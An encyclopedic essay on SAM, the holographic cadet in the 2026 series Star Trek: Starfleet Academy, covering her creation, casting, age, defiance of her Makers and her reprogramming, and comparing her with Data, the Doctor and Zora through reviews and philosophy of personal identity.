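# SAM, the holographic cadet in Star Trek: Starfleet Academy

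## Who is SAM, and how was the character made?

SAM, short for Series Acclimation Mil, is a holographic cadet in *Star Trek: Starfleet Academy*, a television series that premiered on the streaming service Paramount+ on 15 January 2026. The American actor and dancer Kerrice Brooks plays her. SAM comes from Kasq, a planet of conscious holograms, and is the first of them to attend the Academy, Starfleet's school for officers. Her people made her to attend so that she could live among humans and other biological beings and report home on whether holograms could safely join them.

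The series takes place in the 3190s. Ryan Britt's *A Beloved Star Trek Actress Just Rebooted A Classic Character* puts that roughly 790 years after the last of the Next Generation-era shows. Starfleet explores and defends on behalf of the United Federation of Planets, an alliance of worlds that includes Earth. More than a century before SAM enrols, a disaster called the Burn destroyed every ship with an active warp core, the reactor that powers faster-than-light travel. Worlds lost touch with one another, many left the Federation, and the Academy closed. In the earlier series *Star Trek: Discovery*, the crew of the starship *Discovery* eventually found the cause, and the Federation began to rebuild. SAM belongs to the first new class of cadets in over a century.

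Much of their schooling happens aboard the USS *Athena*, a starship that serves as the main campus building when docked in San Francisco. Its captain, Nahla Ake (Holly Hunter), is also the Academy's chancellor. She is part Lanthanite, a very long-lived species, and at over 400 years old, as KQED noted, she remembers the Federation before the Burn. So does the Doctor (Robert Picardo), the holographic physician from *Star Trek: Voyager* (1995–2001), who now teaches. SAM's closest classmates are Caleb Mir, a human fugitive and gifted hacker who is looking for his mother; Jay-Den Kraag, a Klingon who would rather practise medicine than fight; Genesis Lythe, an admiral's daughter; and Darem Reymi, a rich, competitive Khionian who is the first of his species to join Starfleet.

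### Photonics, Kasq and the Makers

A hologram in *Star Trek* is a computer program with a body shaped by light and made solid by force fields. Most holograms are scenery or tools, but a few become conscious. SlashFilm's *What Are Photonics?* traces the idea to a 1988 episode of *The Next Generation*, in which the crew ask the ship's computer for an opponent clever enough to challenge the android Data, and it creates a Professor Moriarty who knows that he exists. The Doctor, on *Voyager*, developed more gradually. He began as an emergency program and grew a personality and ambitions only because the ship's medical staff had died and the crew had to leave him running around the clock. The series' word for a conscious hologram is "photonic", and anyone with a biological body is an "organic".

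SAM comes from a society of photonics, unlike Moriarty and the Doctor, who became conscious on ships full of organics. SlashFilm supposes that this society was old enough by the 32nd century to have turned isolationist. The Kasqians who created SAM are her Makers. They look like streams of pure energy, and one of them, voiced by Chiwetel Ejiofor, speaks for the rest.

In the premiere, SAM gives her sole purpose as "reintegrating with organic life forms". The fifth episode, which has SAM's full name as its title, explains the "re-". Organics created the Makers, who evolved and became conscious. The Makers now want contact with other species but fear that organics will try to use them again. According to The TV Cave's *Starfleet Academy Season 1 Episode 5 Review*, the two sides parted when "they left them", which could mean either party left. The organics probably did, since *Starfleet Academy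 Episode 5 “Series Acclimation Mil” Turns Hologram Heartbreak* (2026) describes the Kasqians as holograms "who have never left their world".

SAM's first task is to explain organics to the Makers in a weekly report, so that they can decide whether to trust organics at all. After the premiere, the critic Keith R.A. DeCandido, in Reactor's *Do not kill your instructor on day one* (2026), saw her as a bridge-builder between Kasq and the rest of the Federation. That role is still planned for later. Her title is emissary, and the post will one day involve diplomacy and settling disputes.

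SAM finds no identifiable pattern in the material. In one example from the fifth episode, Darem's friends dare him to eat a hash of chicken, banana and pudding. Darem knows that Khionians like him cannot digest bananas, but he eats the hash without checking it and vomits coloured glitter, which delights the others. SAM also cannot explain the attraction between Caleb and a cadet named Tarima Sadal, and neither can they.

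### What she can and cannot do

The early episodes mostly put SAM's holographic nature to practical use. In the premiere, pirates cripple the *Athena* with programmable matter, which takes whatever form its controller chooses. SAM finds the frequency that lets Caleb reprogram it, and she also supports Jay-Den through emergency surgery on an injured officer. In the third episode, the cadets play calica, a combat-training sport, against the neighbouring War College, and SAM makes herself permeable so that no one can hit her. She says the rules allow it, but Ex Astris Scientia's reviewer thought that was a stretch. She can also make herself solid enough to hit someone, as she does to a War College cadet in a bar.

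One of SAM's odder limits is that she cannot eat. In the fifth episode she is researching Benjamin Sisko, the captain from *Star Trek: Deep Space Nine* (1993–1999), who vanished some eight centuries earlier. She cooks his favourite dishes, hoping to understand him, but has to ask her friends to describe the food. Caleb asks for access to her primary system and works out how she could taste things. At the bar he also sets her up to get drunk, with each tap counting as one drink. She takes twelve taps, "for science", and is still drunk when she reaches the medical bay. So her missing sense was a gap in her programming that a classmate could fill in an evening.

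SAM does not automatically know herself either. SlashFilm points out that she has to check her program's manifest to learn her own interests. When she takes up the theremin, an electronic instrument played without touching it, her teacher asks why she likes it, and SAM gives a scientific explanation. The teacher then asks what she feels, and SAM needs the rest of the episode to find an answer.

SAM is eager to please but slow to notice when she has offended someone. In the premiere, she explains that she goes by SAM "in the interest of not being mocked mercilessly by my fellow ...". By the fifth episode she has counted 684 variations on her name and answers to all of them with equal enthusiasm, though her favourite is "Queen Sam Samillina of Samonita". In the same episode, she walks into a club for students from Bajor, a planet whose people revere Sisko as a religious figure. She implies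 that their beliefs about him are nonsense and ends up in the chancellor's office.

### How old is SAM?

The Makers programmed SAM to feel 17, but published figures for how long she has existed differ a good deal. At San Diego Comic-Con in 2025, half a year before the premiere, Brooks said that SAM "was literally only created, like weeks ago", as quoted in Popverse's *Kerrice Brooks’ S.A.M. promises to be the most fascinating character*. Some outlets still described her as weeks old the following February. Shortly before the premiere, Redshirts Always Die's *Star Trek actor reveals 'it can be scary' playing Starfleet Academy character* gave her age as four months, as did The Geekiary's later *Star Trek* review of the fifth episode.

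In that episode, SAM tells the audience that she was created on Kasq 217 days earlier, a figure that The Geek Twins (2026) and The TV Cave both give in their recaps. The TV Cave adds that she has been at the Academy for 97 days, which means she arrived at 120 days old, or almost exactly four months. "Four months" is therefore right for SAM when she enrols, but about three months out of date by the fifth episode. The 97 comes from a single, careless recap (it has her created on "a HomeWorld Podcast"), but it fits the four-month figure too closely to be a slip.

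Time runs much faster on Kasq than on Earth. In the eighth episode, seventeen years pass on Kasq during two weeks on Earth, a ratio of about 440 to 1. If SAM's first 120 days were Kasq days, less than seven hours passed on Earth between her creation and her enrolment. It is unclear whether she counts in Kasq days or Earth days, and the writers may not have had the ratio in mind when they chose the number.

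Brooks calls SAM a newborn. She told the Comic-Con audience that SAM "brings absolutely no baggage", because no environment has shaped her. Tawny Newsome, who co-wrote the fifth episode, described SAM in The Nerds of Color's *Tawny Newsome and Cirroc Lofton Honor Sisko’s Legacy* (2026) as partly a blank slate and partly the product of "predetermined ideas about what it must be like to be a teenager". By this account, SAM does have baggage, which came from the Makers, who had never met a teenager. She has an adolescent's feelings but never had a childhood, and the writers draw on this late in the season.

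### Writing and casting the part

Newsome voiced Beckett Mariner in the animated *Star Trek* comedy *Lower Decks* before she joined the *Starfleet Academy* writers' room. Gaia Violo, the series' creator, wrote the premiere in which SAM first appears, but Brooks credits Newsome with the character. "Tawny created and developed [Sam]", she says in the Television Academy's *Starfleet Academy's Love Letter to Star Trek* (2026). Lyvie Scott, in *Kerrice Brooks Unpacks Starfleet Academy’s Torch-Passing Deep Space Nine Tribute*, more cautiously calls Newsome "one of the minds behind SAM's creation", which is probably the safer description because SAM came out of a writers' room.

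According to Brooks, Newsome also argued to the other writers that SAM, as a character who stands for the future of humanity, "has to be a Black woman". Brooks was recounting a conversation, so the wording may not be exact, but the substance fits what Newsome herself told Scott. Newsome said that without Avery Brooks (no relation), who played Sisko and was the first Black actor to lead a *Star Trek* series, there would be no SAM, Mariner or Michael Burnham, the heroine of *Discovery*. She wanted a Black female character to connect the old shows with the new one.

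Alex Kurtzman, who runs the series with Noga Landau, told Entertainment Weekly that SAM was originally "a very different character" and that nobody in the first round of auditions was quite right until Brooks came in. He said her voice was nothing like the one in the script. He and Landau called each other, agreed that they were "in the presence of a genius", cast her at once and rewrote the part to suit her.

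Kurtzman does not say how different the earlier SAM was, but Brooks remembers that her first audition scene was a speech to the camera about the number of species in the Federation and the fact that there has only ever been, and will only ever be, one SAM. A version of that speech opens the fifth episode. So the premise of a one-of-a-kind being who explains herself to an audience existed before Brooks was cast. The rewriting seems to have mainly changed how SAM talks, so both accounts could be true.

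Paramount+ announced the casting in July 2024, in *Meet the New Class of Cadets in Star Trek*. Brooks had danced for artists including Billie Eilish and Kanye West, and had just made her first feature film, *My Old Ass*. She did not grow up on *Star Trek*, so the production gave her a list of episodes to watch, mostly from *Deep Space Nine* and *Voyager*. She also kept a journal for SAM to track how the character spent her time and what she was learning. Brooks feels like SAM "in a lot of ways". She changed schools and dance studios often as a child, and told Scott that she used to turn up to recitals in sequined shorts and a fedora because she thought she was Bruno Mars.

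The actor modeled her performance mainly on Jake Sisko, the captain's son in *Deep Space Nine*. She admired how he carried the pressure of having a great parent without knowing what he wanted to do himself. From Data she took his sincere effort to connect and his seriousness about his job. She also says she stole freely from David Jonsson's android in the film *Alien: Romulus*, which came out just as shooting began. The *Voyager* episodes about a hologram's right to feel and to exist led her to draw on Picardo too, but only a little. She said the Doctor's emotions come out as irritation, while SAM's come out as "deeper curiosity". SAM stays with a bad experience as readily as a good one because she doesn't know how to run away from it.

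### SAM among Star Trek's outsiders

Scott places SAM in a line of characters who look at humanity from the outside. It begins with Spock, the half-Vulcan science officer of the original series, and runs through Data to the Doctor. Seven of Nine also belongs in it, as a *Voyager* crew member who was absorbed as a child by the Borg, a cybernetic collective, and has to learn to be an individual again. All of these characters, including SAM, give the writers someone with a reason to ask naive questions about ordinary behaviour. Newsome said that such a wide-eyed character is a good one to bring an audience along with.

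Unlike Spock, who suppresses his emotions, and Data, who has none for most of his time on screen and wishes he were more human, SAM has had emotions since her first day. Newsome also drew this contrast with Data, explaining that the Makers gave SAM a teenager's outlook from the start but she lacks the experience to make sense of it. SAM is also popular, which is unusual for this type of character, and people in the Academy's corridors are pleased to see her. Spock's and Data's crewmates often treated them as curiosities, and in the Doctor's first months on *Voyager*, the crew would leave the room and forget to switch him off.

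SAM also has a people of her own, whereas Data was close to unique, the Doctor had no society of his own kind to go back to, and Seven had lost hers. She is in touch with Kasq every week. Suspicion usually falls on the artificial character, but here it falls on the humans, most of whom don't know they are being assessed. The closest thing she has to a predecessor is the Doctor, a photonic who has lived among organics for centuries and has even given himself an ageing subroutine to put them at ease. SAM asks him to be her mentor almost as soon as they meet, and he all but runs away.

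## Is SAM a person or an instrument of her Makers?

SAM's classmates never ask whether she is a person. They drag her into dares, let her cook for them and take her drinking. The Makers, who are photonics themselves, know that she is conscious but treat her much like a probe. These attitudes conflict in the fifth episode, "Series Acclimation Mil", which Kirsten Beyer and Tawny Newsome wrote and Paramount+ released on 5 February 2026.

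### The Makers' orders

During SAM's theremin lesson, the Makers pull her back to Kasq before she can tell her teacher what she feels. They tell her, "What you feel is irrelevant to your mission" (quoted in Ex Astris Scientia). When SAM contradicts them, they reply that music won't help photonics and order her to enrol in a seminar called Confronting the Unexplainable. They transport her to the classroom although the semester is nearly over.

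The Makers want data about organics, but as Pop Heist's reviewer points out, these orders take away the experiences that would give the data any meaning. So the orders are bad even by the Makers' own standards, and SAM could disobey them and still serve the mission.

Professor Illa, whom Newsome plays, tells SAM it is too late to join the seminar. SAM offers to make up the work by solving one of its mysteries, the disappearance of Benjamin Sisko. She picks Sisko because he was an emissary too.

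Partway through her research, her friends freeze in mid-movement and the Makers recall her again. They give her seven days. If she fails, she will "cease being useful", as The TV Cave puts it, and they will bring her back to Kasq for good and cut off all contact with organics. (By the time ratio in the eighth episode, a ten-minute talk on Kasq takes little more than a second on Earth, which would explain why everyone seems to stop. It would also make SAM's week more than eight years long for the Makers.)

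### Why Benjamin Sisko?

Sisko commanded Deep Space Nine, a space station near Bajor. He was the first person to contact the bodiless beings who live in a nearby wormhole. The Bajorans worship these beings as the Prophets and considered Sisko their Emissary, a title he did not want. He later learned that the Prophets had arranged his birth by having one of them take over his mother's body. In the last episode of *Deep Space Nine*, which aired in 1999, he stopped the Prophets' enemies in the Fire Caves of Bajor and joined the Prophets outside ordinary time. He appeared to his wife, Kasidy Yates, and promised to come back. Starfleet still lists him as missing.

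The writers first considered a test on several famous captains, according to SlashFilm's *The Original Plan For Star Trek*. They chose Sisko after Newsome objected that they couldn't keep calling SAM an emissary "and not have it be about Sisko". Ex Astris Scientia's reviewer found the link contrived and thought the two had nothing else in common, and the episode's history partly supports this view. But Newsome, who credits Gaia Violo with creating SAM, told TV Guide that their jobs matched as well. Sisko was "a bridge between worlds" for peoples who could not otherwise communicate, and SAM is supposed to become one. A similarity that matters more for the question of personhood is that, in both cases, someone made a person to do a job they already had in mind.

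SAM begins by collecting facts. She dismisses the Bajor club's faith much as the Makers have just dismissed her music. Chancellor Ake explains that Bajorans no longer display Sisko's face because they believe he has moved beyond having a body, and she encourages SAM to keep asking questions. In a virtual copy of the Sisko Museum, SAM opens an Orb, a relic Bajorans use to reach the Prophets, and asks Sisko how to be what her Makers need. She then plays a recording of Sisko's son, Jake, and asks what made his father a great emissary. Jake says he knew Sisko only as a great man, and talks about baseball and cooking.

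The night at the bar is also officially research, since Sisko once went there. Drunk, SAM tells Caleb to stop avoiding Tarima. She decides that Sisko really wanted evenings like this one with his friends, and laments that he had to leave them. Then she punches a War College cadet and starts a brawl. When she later asks the Doctor how Jake could bear to lose his father, he curtly tells her that people get over it.

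Hussain and McDevitt's *Office Hours* quotes the bleak conclusion she has reached by morning: "Emissaries who succeed lose everything they love, and emissaries who fail do too." Sisko succeeded and lost his family, and SAM is about to fail and lose her friends. She thinks that if others planned both their lives in advance, neither of them ever had a life of their own.

### Jake's answer

Illa gives SAM the only copy of *Anslem*, Jake's unpublished book about his father. Illa has it because she carries Dax, a long-lived symbiont whose earlier hosts were Sisko's friends. As SAM reads, Jake appears and talks to her. Different reviewers took him for a hologram, a ghost or a product of SAM's imagination.

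Jake accepts most of what SAM has worked out. The Prophets made his father and took him away, and without them neither father nor son would have existed. "He did what the Prophets needed, but he did it his way," Jake says, according to AIPT. For example, the Prophets warned Sisko that he would know only sorrow if he married Kasidy, but he married her anyway, and Jake counts the time that followed among the family's happiest. Jake adds that the Prophets were sometimes wrong, and that they and Sisko learned from each other.

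SAM had assumed that whoever assigns a role also decides how to carry it out. Jake's story is a counterexample, though Sisko's situation only partly matches hers. He had a career and a son before he heard of the Prophets, while SAM has had her mission for her entire existence. Her Makers also require weekly reports, which the Prophets did not.

SAM tells the Makers that understanding organics will take time, and that she will be their emissary on her own terms and report when she chooses. They warn her that this defiance will make her fail. She replies that her defiance is why she will succeed, and that she "can live with that".

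Newsome told TV Guide that she put that line into the script six or seven times, because it kept disappearing from new drafts. It comes from "In the Pale Moonlight", a 1998 episode of *Deep Space Nine* in which Sisko confesses to lies, bribery and complicity in murder to bring an ally into a war. He insists that he can live with it, but is plainly trying to convince himself. SAM has only refused to give up the theremin and her friends, so the line is a little too weighty for her situation. She is still taking a real risk, because the Makers have not withdrawn their threat.

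SAM also keeps her job with the Makers, although she has just learned that her life need not follow their plan and could have asked to be an ordinary cadet. She says, in effect, that she knows better than they do how to carry out their work.

### Recalled and reprogrammed

After the premiere, Ex Astris Scientia's reviewer argued that having a purpose is part of being a hologram. Programming lacks the randomness of genetics, so "you don't just create one blindly". That fairly describes how SAM came to exist, but it doesn't settle what she owes anyone. Human parents have had children to work a farm or inherit a throne, and most people now think such a child may refuse.

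The better reason to call SAM an instrument is that the Makers still control her. They can remove her from a room mid-conversation. Her reply changes how she intends to behave, but not their power over her. Kneel Before Blog's reviewer noticed that the episode ends without showing the consequences of her refusal, and three episodes later the Maker decides to terminate her. The philosopher Philip Pettit would say that SAM is still unfree at this point, however much she enjoys herself, because he considers anyone with a master unfree, even if the master is lenient.

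Caleb has power over SAM as well. Once he has access to her primary system, he tries out changes to her hair and clothes, then moves on to food and drink. Ex Astris Scientia's reviewer thought the attempt to give her taste failed and The TV Cave's thought it worked, but they agree that she got drunk. Caleb asks first, and SAM chooses the dose. Her consent is limited, though, because she has never been drunk and cannot know what she is agreeing to. The same is true of anyone drinking for the first time, but SAM also gives a friend control of her whole mind, which few of them do.

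Ex Astris Scientia's reviewer wondered why Caleb couldn't have made SAM drunk without making her violent, as if the violence were a setting he had overlooked. The Doctor, however, who is also a hologram, holds SAM responsible for the punch, as he would any other cadet. He sends Caleb and the others back to their quarters and keeps her behind to tell her how disappointed he is.

### Talking to the camera

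SAM tells the viewer much of this herself. Before the story starts, a scrawl crosses out the CBS Studios logo, and "A Story About Me" appears in crayon beside a stick figure. SAM then speaks to the camera while drawings and notes fill the screen around her.

Alex Kurtzman suggested breaking the usual format because he felt that an episode about a non-organic character should look different. Newsome said she embraced the idea partly because nobody knew much about Kasq yet, so she and Beyer could design its people. Since Kasqians process information differently from organics, the episode could also present information differently. The format suited her too, as she had written mostly sketch comedy until then. Brooks told Television Academy that the draft she read had no animated touches, whereas Newsome remembers many of the graphics from her first draft. Both may be right, because the writers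 had to cut the first draft from 72 pages to about 48 and could have removed the graphics, then restored them later.

*Evil Doctor, Ethical Android*, a scholarly article on *Star Trek*'s artificial characters, argues that the creators of *The Next Generation* made sure viewers could never know whether Data was truly conscious. Viewers could only watch him and guess. They can hear SAM's thoughts, which Fangirlish's *Star Trek Starfleet Academy Season 1 Episode 5 Review* (2026) calls "the inner monologue of a being that isn't human". A sceptic could still say that a program might produce such a monologue and feel nothing, but by the conventions of television, a narrator who confides in the audience has a mind.

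Brooks came to think that SAM was dictating a letter to Sisko, so "monologue" may not be quite the right word. If so, SAM describes organics twice in this episode, in a weekly report to Makers who have told her to leave out her feelings and in a letter full of those feelings. AIPT's reviewer reasonably complained that the graphics crowd the opening and then mostly disappear. After that, the audience is mostly back to watching SAM from the outside.

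### What organics did to photonics

The Makers have a reason for being so controlling. CinemaBlend's Mick Joest wrote that SAM's task is to see whether photonics can rejoin organics "without fear of enslavement and forced servitude". The phrase is Joest's, and Newsome, whom he was interviewing, does not mention slavery in the article. She told TV Guide only that the Kasqians have questions about organics after years without contact.

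Other viewers of the episode understood the history much as Joest did, however. According to The Geek Twins' recap, organics created photonics as servants, and according to *Starfleet Academy Episode 5 “Series Acclimation Mil” Turns Hologram Heartbreak*, the creators saw them as slaves. Kneel Before Blog's reviewer used the word "enslaved", while The TV Cave's wrote only that organics used them. So the photonics of Kasq did once serve organics, though "slavery" may be the reviewers' word rather than the script's.

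It is less clear whether the photonics were already conscious when the two sides parted. According to Kneel Before Blog, they were, and they rejected their enslavers. The other two recaps that cover the point put consciousness after the parting. The order matters morally because the Makers are survivors of slavery only if they were conscious before the parting. If they became conscious later, the organics were using machines that could not yet suffer, and the Makers are afraid of something that never happened to them as conscious beings. On balance, the recaps favour the later date, although the builders who abandoned the holograms may not have checked whether they were conscious.

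Photonics elsewhere were treated no better. *Star Trek Discovery Explains Why Kirk and Picard Never Trust Holograms* (2019) describes Starfleet as having created "a race of sentient slaves" in the Doctor's time. Hussain and McDevitt called Kasq's distrust "pretty justified if you've watched Voyager".

Yet the Makers have done to SAM much of what they fear from organics. They built a photonic to do a job, they judge her by her usefulness, and they tell her that her feelings are irrelevant. They also send her alone into the danger they want to avoid.

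### Data, the Doctor and Zora

In three earlier *Star Trek* stories, an artificial being's standing depended on an official's decision. In the first, "The Measure of a Man", a 1989 episode of *The Next Generation*, Starfleet scientist Bruce Maddox wants to take Data apart to learn how to build more androids. Data tries to resign, but Maddox argues that Data is Starfleet's property and can no more refuse than a ship's computer can refuse a refit.

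At the hearing, Maddox offers intelligence, self-awareness and consciousness as the three criteria for sentience. Captain Picard gets him to grant that Data is intelligent, and demonstrates Data's self-awareness by having him describe what he stands to lose. Then Picard asks what Starfleet will have done if it builds thousands of Datas and they turn out to be conscious. The judge, Phillipa Louvois, rules that Data is not property and has the freedom to choose, but admits that she doesn't know whether he has a soul.

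The Doctor won less in *Voyager*'s "Author, Author" (2001), in which a publisher releases an early draft of his interactive novel about a mistreated hologram against his wishes. In the dispute that follows, described in *Star Trek Voyager Rewatch* (2021), the publisher argues that the Doctor is "merely a program". Captain Janeway proposes that the crew testify to his individuality, and one of their examples is the time he disobeyed her in order to help a group of holograms. The arbitrator is not prepared to call the Doctor a person, but stretches the legal definition of an artist to include him, so he regains control of his book. Other holograms of his model gain nothing directly. Starfleet had put them to work in mines, where the novel later became an inspiration, according to BreezeWiki, a mirror of a fan encyclopedia.

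The third case is much closer to SAM's time. In *Discovery*'s "...But to Connect" (2021), the ship's computer, Zora, has developed emotions and withholds coordinates because she fears for the crew. Starfleet bans sentient AIs from being part of a ship's systems, so an official named Kovich comes to assess her. The engineer Paul Stamets distrusts Zora until she offers him a way to shut her down, which persuades him that he doesn't need one. Kovich accepts that she is a new form of life, so the ban doesn't apply to her, and she joins Starfleet.

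SAM needs no such hearing to enrol, and this time photonics are deciding whether organics are fit company. Given the mines, that is a fair question. But SAM's own people are judging her too, and the older cases seem to support seeing her as a person. Janeway's crew treated disobedience as evidence that the Doctor was an individual, and SAM disobeys her Makers to their faces. Zora's off switch became a sign of trust once Stamets declined to use it, but the Makers threaten SAM with something similar.

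### Does the series skip the hard question?

"Series Acclimation Mil" contains no argument against the view that holograms only imitate feelings. The closest it comes to a test is at the Bajor club, when a student holds SAM's ear, the Bajoran way of reading a person's *pagh*, or life force, and says that hers is strong. Ex Astris Scientia's reviewer assumed that he was lying, because *pagh* was unlikely to be part of her program. The writers take SAM's inner life for granted, which removes the doubt that made Data's hearing gripping and makes it very easy to side with her.

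But the hearings did not settle the matter either. Louvois did not decide whether Data had a soul, and the arbitrator did not decide whether the Doctor was a person. Data won the right to choose without anyone proving that he was conscious, and Beyer and Newsome start from roughly that point. The Makers also show why autonomy deserves a story of its own. They cannot doubt that a photonic has feelings, yet they overrule SAM's. They would have learned nothing from a ruling that she is conscious, so autonomy is the better question to ask, at least for this episode.

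SAM's rebellion might itself be part of her programming, since the Makers programmed her to feel 17 and teenagers often defy their parents. Kneel Before Blog quotes a line from the episode that raises this puzzle: "If our choices determine who we are, what determines our choices?" Jake's story suggests an answer that philosophers call compatibilism, the view that a choice can be free even if something caused it. The Prophets arranged Sisko's existence, but he considered their warning about Kasidy and married her anyway. SAM likewise knows her orders and the penalty when she refuses. The Makers could presumably have built an emissary who would never think of refusing, but she would have given up the theremin when told to and had much less to report to them.

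## Is the SAM who returns from Kasq the same person?

When SAM defies her Makers in the fifth episode, they threaten to bring her home for good. Three episodes later, she goes home because she is dying. The cadet who comes back has two pasts, her first 209 days at the Academy and a seventeen-year childhood that followed. Her friends treat her as the SAM they knew. Whether they are right depends on what made her SAM in the first place and on some details the episode leaves vague.

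### The injury

In "Come, Let's Away", the sixth episode, cadets from the Academy and the War College board the derelict USS *Miyazaki* to practise restoring its power. Its crew died more than a century ago when an experimental drive failed. The Furies, a gang of cannibalistic scavengers, take the cadets hostage. SAM gets the main computer running again and the cadets seal themselves on the bridge, but the Furies break through, shoot SAM and kill B'Avi, a War College cadet. Aboard the *Athena*, Tarima, a telepath, tears out the implant that restrains her powers and kills the Furies with her mind. She ends the episode in a coma. Gizmodo counted one cadet dead and two in serious condition, Tarima and presumably SAM.

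SAM then starts to glitch. In the next episode she visits a holographic spa in Denver, where engineers patch her program, but the patches fail over the following weeks and she tells nobody. In "The Life of the Stars", written by Gaia Violo and Jane Maggs and released on Paramount+ on 26 February 2026, she collapses in class. Jonathon Wilson, in his recap for Ready Steady Cut, calls the collapse the hologram equivalent of a seizure. The Doctor is annoyed that she hid the problem, and he cannot fix it, so he and Ake take her to Kasq.

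### Overload or a missing childhood?

The Maker runs a diagnostic and announces that life at the Academy has overloaded SAM's systems beyond repair. The Maker complains that the Kasqians took two centuries to build her and the Academy has destroyed her in 209 days, then decides to end her. In his recap on The Film Gordon, Tim Gordon interprets this as mercy, which would make it unlike the earlier threat to recall her for being useless.

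The two centuries look odd beside SAM's statement, in the fifth episode, that she was 217 days old. The time difference may explain it. Two centuries on Kasq take about five and a half months on Earth, so the Makers could have begun designing her less than half a year before they finished. By the same arithmetic, her 209 days at the Academy lasted some 250 years on Kasq, longer than it took to build her. (The writers may never have done this sum.)

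Ake thinks the fault predates the *Miyazaki*. The Makers gave SAM the personality of a seventeen-year-old but not the experience of growing up. Children learn to bear fear and loss gradually, usually with someone to comfort them, and SAM had not learned this when she saw B'Avi die. Recaps differ on who works this out. In Nerdist's recap, the Kasqians themselves admit that they gave her no childhood memories. Reactor's *Theatre Kids* (2026) credits the Doctor with the remedy, but most recaps credit Ake.

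The two diagnoses are compatible, because a system overloads when its load exceeds its capacity. But the Maker's diagnosis implies that organics broke SAM, while Ake's implies that the Makers sent her out unfit for the job they had built her to do, and that they might be able to build her better.

The Doctor is a counterexample to Ake's theory, since he never had a childhood either and has lasted some 800 years. He broke down once, in the 1999 *Voyager* episode "Latent Image", which a commenter on Reactor's review brings up. With two patients dying and time to save only one, he had saved the one he knew better, and he could not stop going over the choice. Captain Janeway first erased his memory of it. After he found out, she let him keep the memory, and the crew took turns sitting with him while he worked through it. So a photonic without a childhood can sometimes recover from a trauma with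 time and company. SAM had hidden her symptoms for weeks, so it may have been too late for that to help her.

### Seventeen years in two weeks

Ake proposes that the Kasqians remake SAM as a baby and that the Doctor stay to raise her. He refuses, then gives in. A montage shows SAM growing up from infancy. Twins play her as a baby, and TrekCore's *1.08* credits Sophia Wynter as Child SAM. By the time SAM is seventeen again, two weeks have passed on Earth.

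Earlier in the episode, the characters say that five years on Kasq equal three days on Earth. That ratio is closer to 600 to 1 than 440 to 1, and would make the whole childhood last ten days on Earth. The journey might account for the other four days.

Ake seems to have spent the full seventeen years on Kasq too. As a commenter on Reactor recalls her closing log, she says that SAM and the Doctor "weren't the only ones" to spend seventeen years there, and the site's reviewer also assumed that she had lived through all of them. Ake is over 400, so this may not have been long for her. Other viewers supposed that she waited outside the fast time, because the childhood scenes never show her, but she would still have waited two weeks. The episode therefore doesn't support Britt's claim, in *Why Star Trek Just Returned To An Underrated Tear-Jerker Episode From 1997*, that it all takes "a few moments"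 for her.

### Belle and *Our Town*

The Doctor has kept SAM at a distance since she first asked him to be her mentor. Robert Picardo told Bleeding Cool that the Doctor first reacted to her with "a combination of fascination and revulsion". SAM fascinates him because she comes from a society of holograms. Picardo added that the organics who created this society died in a plague, leaving the holograms with no one to serve but each other. In recaps of the fifth episode, however, the organics and the holograms part ways, so Picardo's account may come from a different draft of the backstory.

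The Doctor's revulsion turns out to be mostly fear. In *Voyager*'s "Real Life" (1997), he creates a holographic wife and two children to find out what having a family is like. They are too perfect at first, so the engineer B'Elanna Torres makes the program less predictable. The Doctor's daughter, Belle, then suffers a fatal injury playing a sport. He shuts the program down rather than watch her die, but his crewmate Tom Paris persuades him to go back and say goodbye. *Voyager* never mentioned the family again. In "The Life of the Stars", the Doctor tells Ake that SAM has always reminded him of Belle and that he cannot go through losing a child again. When the Maker examines SAM, the Doctor will not hold her hand. He takes it later, when she is lifeless, and apologises.

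Several viewers found 800 years of grief for Belle hard to believe. One Reactor commenter pointed out that she was a simulated character who only imitated a child, and that the Doctor's first instinct had been to switch her off. The same commenter suggested that his grief could be made believable if, as he outlived one friend after another, his first loss came to stand for all of them. That would also explain why he grieves for Belle in particular, even though he had a family in another *Voyager* episode, during three years on a planet where time also ran fast. Noga Landau told Britt that the producers offered Picardo the chance to become a father "for real this time". Unlike Belle, SAM is conscious and can love him back.

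Back on Earth, the other cadets are studying Thornton Wilder's *Our Town* (1938), which SAM chose, with Sylvia Tilly, an officer from *Discovery* whom Ake has brought in to help them with their grief. In the last act, a young woman named Emily, who has died in childbirth, relives her twelfth birthday and realizes that people hardly notice their lives while they are living them. SAM was going to play Emily, but before leaving for Kasq she writes a note giving the part to Tarima. Emily's story still parallels SAM's more closely than Tarima's, although SAM gets a whole childhood she never had, while Emily returns to a single day of hers and cannot bear to stay.

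TrekNews sees the Doctor as the play's Stage Manager, who stands outside the story and explains it. It also notes that Wilder's sparse lighting carries over to Kasq. On the way there, the Doctor remarks that memories are colourless until feelings attach to them. The Kasqians receive their visitors in a black-and-white illusion, and Kasq gains colour when the Doctor starts to raise SAM.

### Memory, program and history

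The recaps agree that the remade SAM remembers both her time at the Academy and her seventeen years with the Doctor. As Britt stresses, she and the Doctor lived through those years together, so her childhood is more than a set of memories the Kasqians loaded into her.

It is less clear when she got the older memories back. If she had them as a baby, she remembered the *Miyazaki* before she had learned to cope with anything, which would defeat the purpose of giving her a childhood. More likely they returned when she was older, in which case she grew up on Kasq for years without knowing she had been a cadet.

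The philosopher John Locke argued in the 17th century that a person extends as far back as her consciousness of past actions. By this test, the cadet who returns is SAM, because she remembers the theremin and the punch she threw at the bar. Locke would still hold her responsible for the punch. She is also embarrassed by her first months, which suggests she sees that behaviour as her own.

The girl on Kasq is harder to account for on Locke's theory. If she remembered nothing of the Academy, the theory implies that she was not the same person as the cadet, yet the older SAM remembers being both. Thomas Reid raised a similar puzzle in 1785 about an old general who remembers being a young officer but has forgotten being the boy the officer remembered. Locke's later defenders reply that a series of overlapping memories is enough to make someone the same person. The cadet and the girl are connected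 in this way, but only through the older SAM.

Memories can also be copied. The Kasqians could presumably have given the same 209 days of memories to two children, who would both remember being SAM without being the same person as each other. Derek Parfit concluded from cases like this, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), that what matters in survival is how far someone's memories and character continue, a matter of degree, rather than identity. On Parfit's view, the dying SAM could expect to keep much of what matters, but less than if the Doctor had cured her.

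Perhaps SAM is her program, and survives for as long as it runs. But if Ake is right, the program was the problem, and the remedy works only by changing it. Ex Astris Scientia's reviewer called the repair "an extensive recoding". Changing a program need not replace a person. When Caleb altered SAM's program to get her drunk and she started a brawl, nobody thought she was a different person. Adding a childhood changes the program far more, and it is hard to say how much change would make her someone else.

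The Doctor's grief also counts against the program view. He could presumably have restarted Belle's program from a point before the accident. He mourned her for 800 years instead, so he evidently did not believe a restart would bring her back. The main difference in SAM's case is that she keeps her memories, including those of dying.

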